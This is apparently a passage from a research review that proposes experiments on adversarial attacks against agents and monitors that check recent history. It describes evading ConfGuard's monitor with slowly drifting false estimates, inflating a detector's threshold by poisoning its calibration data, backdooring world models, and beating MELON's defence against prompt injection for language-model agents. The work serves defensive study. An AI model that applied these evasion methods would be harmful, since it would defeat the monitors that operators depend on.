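Researchers have tested a joint attack of this kind on at least one defence that uses history. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) protects a language-model agent that schedules engine maintenance. A separate model estimates from sensor readings how many cycles of use an engine has left. The true number can't rise, and falls by at most one per cycle, so the monitor projects its recently accepted estimates forward and rejects a new one that is too far from them. For example, an estimate of 50 accepted ten cycles ago projects to about 40 now, so the monitor will reject the new estimate if an attacker suddenly pushes it to 120.

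The adaptive attacker knows the thresholds and the rule that turns estimates into decisions. The estimates that pass the check always form a single range, so Arunkumar and colleagues could calculate the most harmful undetected attack instead of searching for it. With the monitor, this attacker could succeed on 4.6% of sensor windows from healthy engines, down from 52.9%, and could no longer hide a failing engine in any window, down from 15.1%. Two more conventional defences, a statistical outlier detector and adversarial training, failed on about half of the windows.

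This is good evidence that history can help against an informed attacker when the physics is simple and one number summarises the situation. A Pong frame is far more complicated, and the ball can go up or down, so the result may not carry over to Visual Foresight.

Researchers could test this by letting an attacker alter each incoming Pong frame once, with an epsilon of 0.01, and follow gradients through both the policy and the prediction model. As in the speech attack, the attacker would push the observed and predicted frames towards the same harmful action. The researchers should also run the static attack for comparison, fix the false alarm rate at, say, 1%, and then raise epsilon until the attack always works. If defeating the defended agent takes an epsilon only 12% larger than defeating the undefended one, the check adds little protection. If it takes an epsilon ten times larger, Lin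 and colleagues were largely right about the protection that stored frames give. WMAttack's automated search could help find good settings, but it would need a penalty for triggering alarms.

### Starting at the first step

Illusory attacks already begin with the first observation, but no one has tested how much a defence that relies on a clean start loses without one. DMBP assumes that the agent knows its first state, and the tests of DeLorean, the recovery system for drones and rovers, gave each vehicle some genuine history.

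ConfGuard's monitor also begins with an empty history for each engine. Suppose an engine has 60 cycles left, but the attacker makes the first estimate 100, the next 99 and the next 98. The false estimates fall by exactly one per cycle, so the monitor cannot use the physical rule to reject them. The attacker would have to sustain a 40-cycle error with small changes to the sensor readings, which may be difficult.

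An experiment could start the same attack after 0, 1, 3, 10 and 60 clean observations, altering the same number of observations each time. Comparing the harm at a fixed alarm rate would show how much a clean start protects the agent and how quickly that protection fades. Researchers should also test restarts, because an agent that empties its buffer in the middle of a task gives the attacker another chance to strike before the buffer holds any clean observations.

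### Setting off the alarm on purpose

Some attackers may want the detector to raise too many alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes changes to text that make a detector report an attack while the classifier it protects still gives the right answer. The human moderators check the alarms, find nothing wrong and lose trust in the detector. This attack targets a text classifier and the people who supervise it, not a sequential agent.

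For an agent, a false alarm can itself do harm. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) considers a defender who restarts a machine's controller after each alarm, and treats false alarms as an increase in the attack rate. That is reasonable when false alarms come at random, but an attacker who can trigger them would choose the moment when a restart does the most damage.

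Arunkumar and colleagues count forced alarms as a second goal for the attacker, because each one hands the decision to a human and stops the agent from doing useful work. One alarm can also lead to others, because their monitor doesn't add rejected estimates to its history. If the true value has moved, the next few estimates look wrong too. When they set the threshold for each reading separately, aiming for false alarms on 5% of clean readings, the running monitor raised them on 14% in one dataset. Calibrating on whole engine histories corrects the average false-alarm rate, but an attacker might still be able to provoke a run of alarms on one engine.

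In Visual Foresight (2017), agents performed well when they fell back on forecasts, but the static attackers they faced weren't trying to exploit the fallback. A better attacker would trigger an alarm when the forecast is least reliable, such as when a new ball appears in Pong and its direction is hard to predict.

An attacker that triggers the detector's alarm at chosen moments would be easy to test. It would maximise the detector's distance $D$ at those moments, and researchers would measure the agent's return when the alarm lasts for 1, 5, 15 and 60 decisions. The prediction model was trained to predict only five steps ahead, so the 15- and 60-decision alarms should show whether the agent can cope beyond that range. Researchers could compare the results with those from alarms at random moments.

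### Real-time attacks through physical objects

Most of the attackers in the table edit digital observations. Even the robot attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* directly perturbs the policy's input. An attacker who can only place objects or shine lights in front of a camera has much less control and can't easily match a pattern to a particular frame.

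An attacker who uses a repeating pattern doesn't need to synchronize it with the video. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) describes a flicker projected onto a scene in a loop. During training, the researchers shifted the pattern by a random number of frames so that it would work wherever in the loop the video begins. The flicker fooled the video classifier 83% of the time.

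Physical attacks may also have an advantage against agents that use memory. A printed patch is a real object, so it moves correctly as the camera moves, and a prediction model can forecast it like any other object. The patch that Wang, Xu and Li tested on a real robot had this property, and they detected it by comparing camera and joint sensor readings. A check based on temporal coherence alone might have missed it. Flicker is probably easier to detect, unless the prediction model learns its rhythm.

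None of these experiments tests a physical attack that responds to the agent's behaviour against a defence that uses history. Researchers could put a small screen in view of a robot arm and give the attacker a separate camera. They could then compare three attacks, each with the prediction check on and off: a fixed patch, a looped flicker and a pattern that changes with the arm's movements. They should report the delay between the attacker's camera and the screen, since a pattern that arrives late may not match the scene.

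### Poisoned training data

An attacker who has tampered with the training data could make a later attack much easier to hide. Liu and colleagues describe five stages by which such a *backdoor* can affect a world model. The attacker plants a false association in the training data, and it stays hidden during normal tests. An ordinary-looking object later activates it, and the model predicts a false future or chooses a bad action. Finally, the agent stores the result as genuine experience, which may strengthen the association when the agent next learns.

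The data used to set the threshold is an even simpler target. The surgical robot detector of Huang, Cai and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score among 19 successful runs. If an attacker could make one of those runs look very unusual without causing it to fail, the threshold would rise to that run's score, and the detector would not flag any run that scored lower. ConfGuard's threat model excludes this attack by assuming that the attacker can't alter the calibration data.

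Rathbun and colleagues showed that poisoned predictions can plant a hidden trigger in an agent, but they didn't combine this with an attack on its observations at run time. A useful experiment would have four conditions: no attack, poisoned data only, a run-time attack only, and both. In Pong, the attacker might alter 1% of the million frames used to train Visual Foresight's prediction model, so that a faint mark makes the model forecast the ball in the wrong place. If the poisoning and the run-time attack each lowered the agent's score by two points alone but by 30 together, testing them separately would badly understate the danger.

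### When the defender adapts too

A defender can deliberately do something that the attacker doesn't expect. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, add a small extra push $d$ to the controller's normal command $u^*$:

$$u(k) = u^*(k) + d(k), \qquad \|d(k)\|_\infty \le \bar{u}$$

Suppose a robot normally moves one metre per step, and an attacker reports positions from a simulation that does the same. If the robot secretly moves 1.2 metres per step, it should be at 12 metres after ten steps, but the attacker still reports 10. The limit $\bar{u}$ keeps the extra movement from disturbing the task too much.

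Tian and colleagues use trusted sensors to calculate which states the machine could be in, then the set of readings each suspicious sensor could give if it were not under attack. A reading outside that set reveals an attack. They choose each control input to separate the readings expected without an attack from the attacker's likely readings, and they tested the method on a simulated drone with false satellite positioning and laser readings.

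The attacker described as omniscient knows the machine's dynamics, the controller and the alarm threshold, but it reconstructs each command from the controller's formula, which doesn't include the probing push. An illusory attacker's simulation would follow the agent's real commands, including the push. The important test would let the attacker see each command after a delay of 0, 1 or 5 steps. With no delay, probing alone may reveal nothing.

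Random checks have a mixed record. The speech defence could transcribe a randomly chosen share of the recording, from 20% to 80%. Tramèr and colleagues beat it by making the attack work at 25%, 50% and 75% at once, which also covered the values in between. AdvIT still detected attacks despite the random noise in its flow, but the attacker it faced had no control over earlier frames.

Keeping a defence secret also does little to stop attacks. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs a language-model agent a second time with a hidden instruction in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions both times, a malicious text is probably directing it. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

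Randomness helps only when the attacker can't satisfy every version of the check. If a defender picks one of three checks at random at each step, an attack that can pass only two of them has a 1.7% chance of surviving ten steps. An evaluation should therefore test attacks designed to pass every version jointly before concluding that randomness makes the defence more robust.

A trusted sensor limits the attacker more, but only if it measures something that the attacker's false observations misrepresent. For example, a drone's altimeter won't reveal that its reported east-west position is false. Researchers could repeat the illusory attack on HalfCheetah while preventing the attacker from changing one of the numbers in each observation. Running this test once for each number would show which sensors are worth protecting, provided the attacker knows which number is trusted and learns a new attack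 each time.

Defenders also need to be careful when planning around measured error rates. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that a defender can estimate false alarm rates from normal data, but missed detection rates are harder to estimate without representative attacks. An adaptive attacker makes this estimate even harder, because the share of attacks the detector misses changes as the attacker learns. A fair test of an adaptive defender would let the attacker retrain after every change to the defence and record whether the harm settles down or keeps returning.
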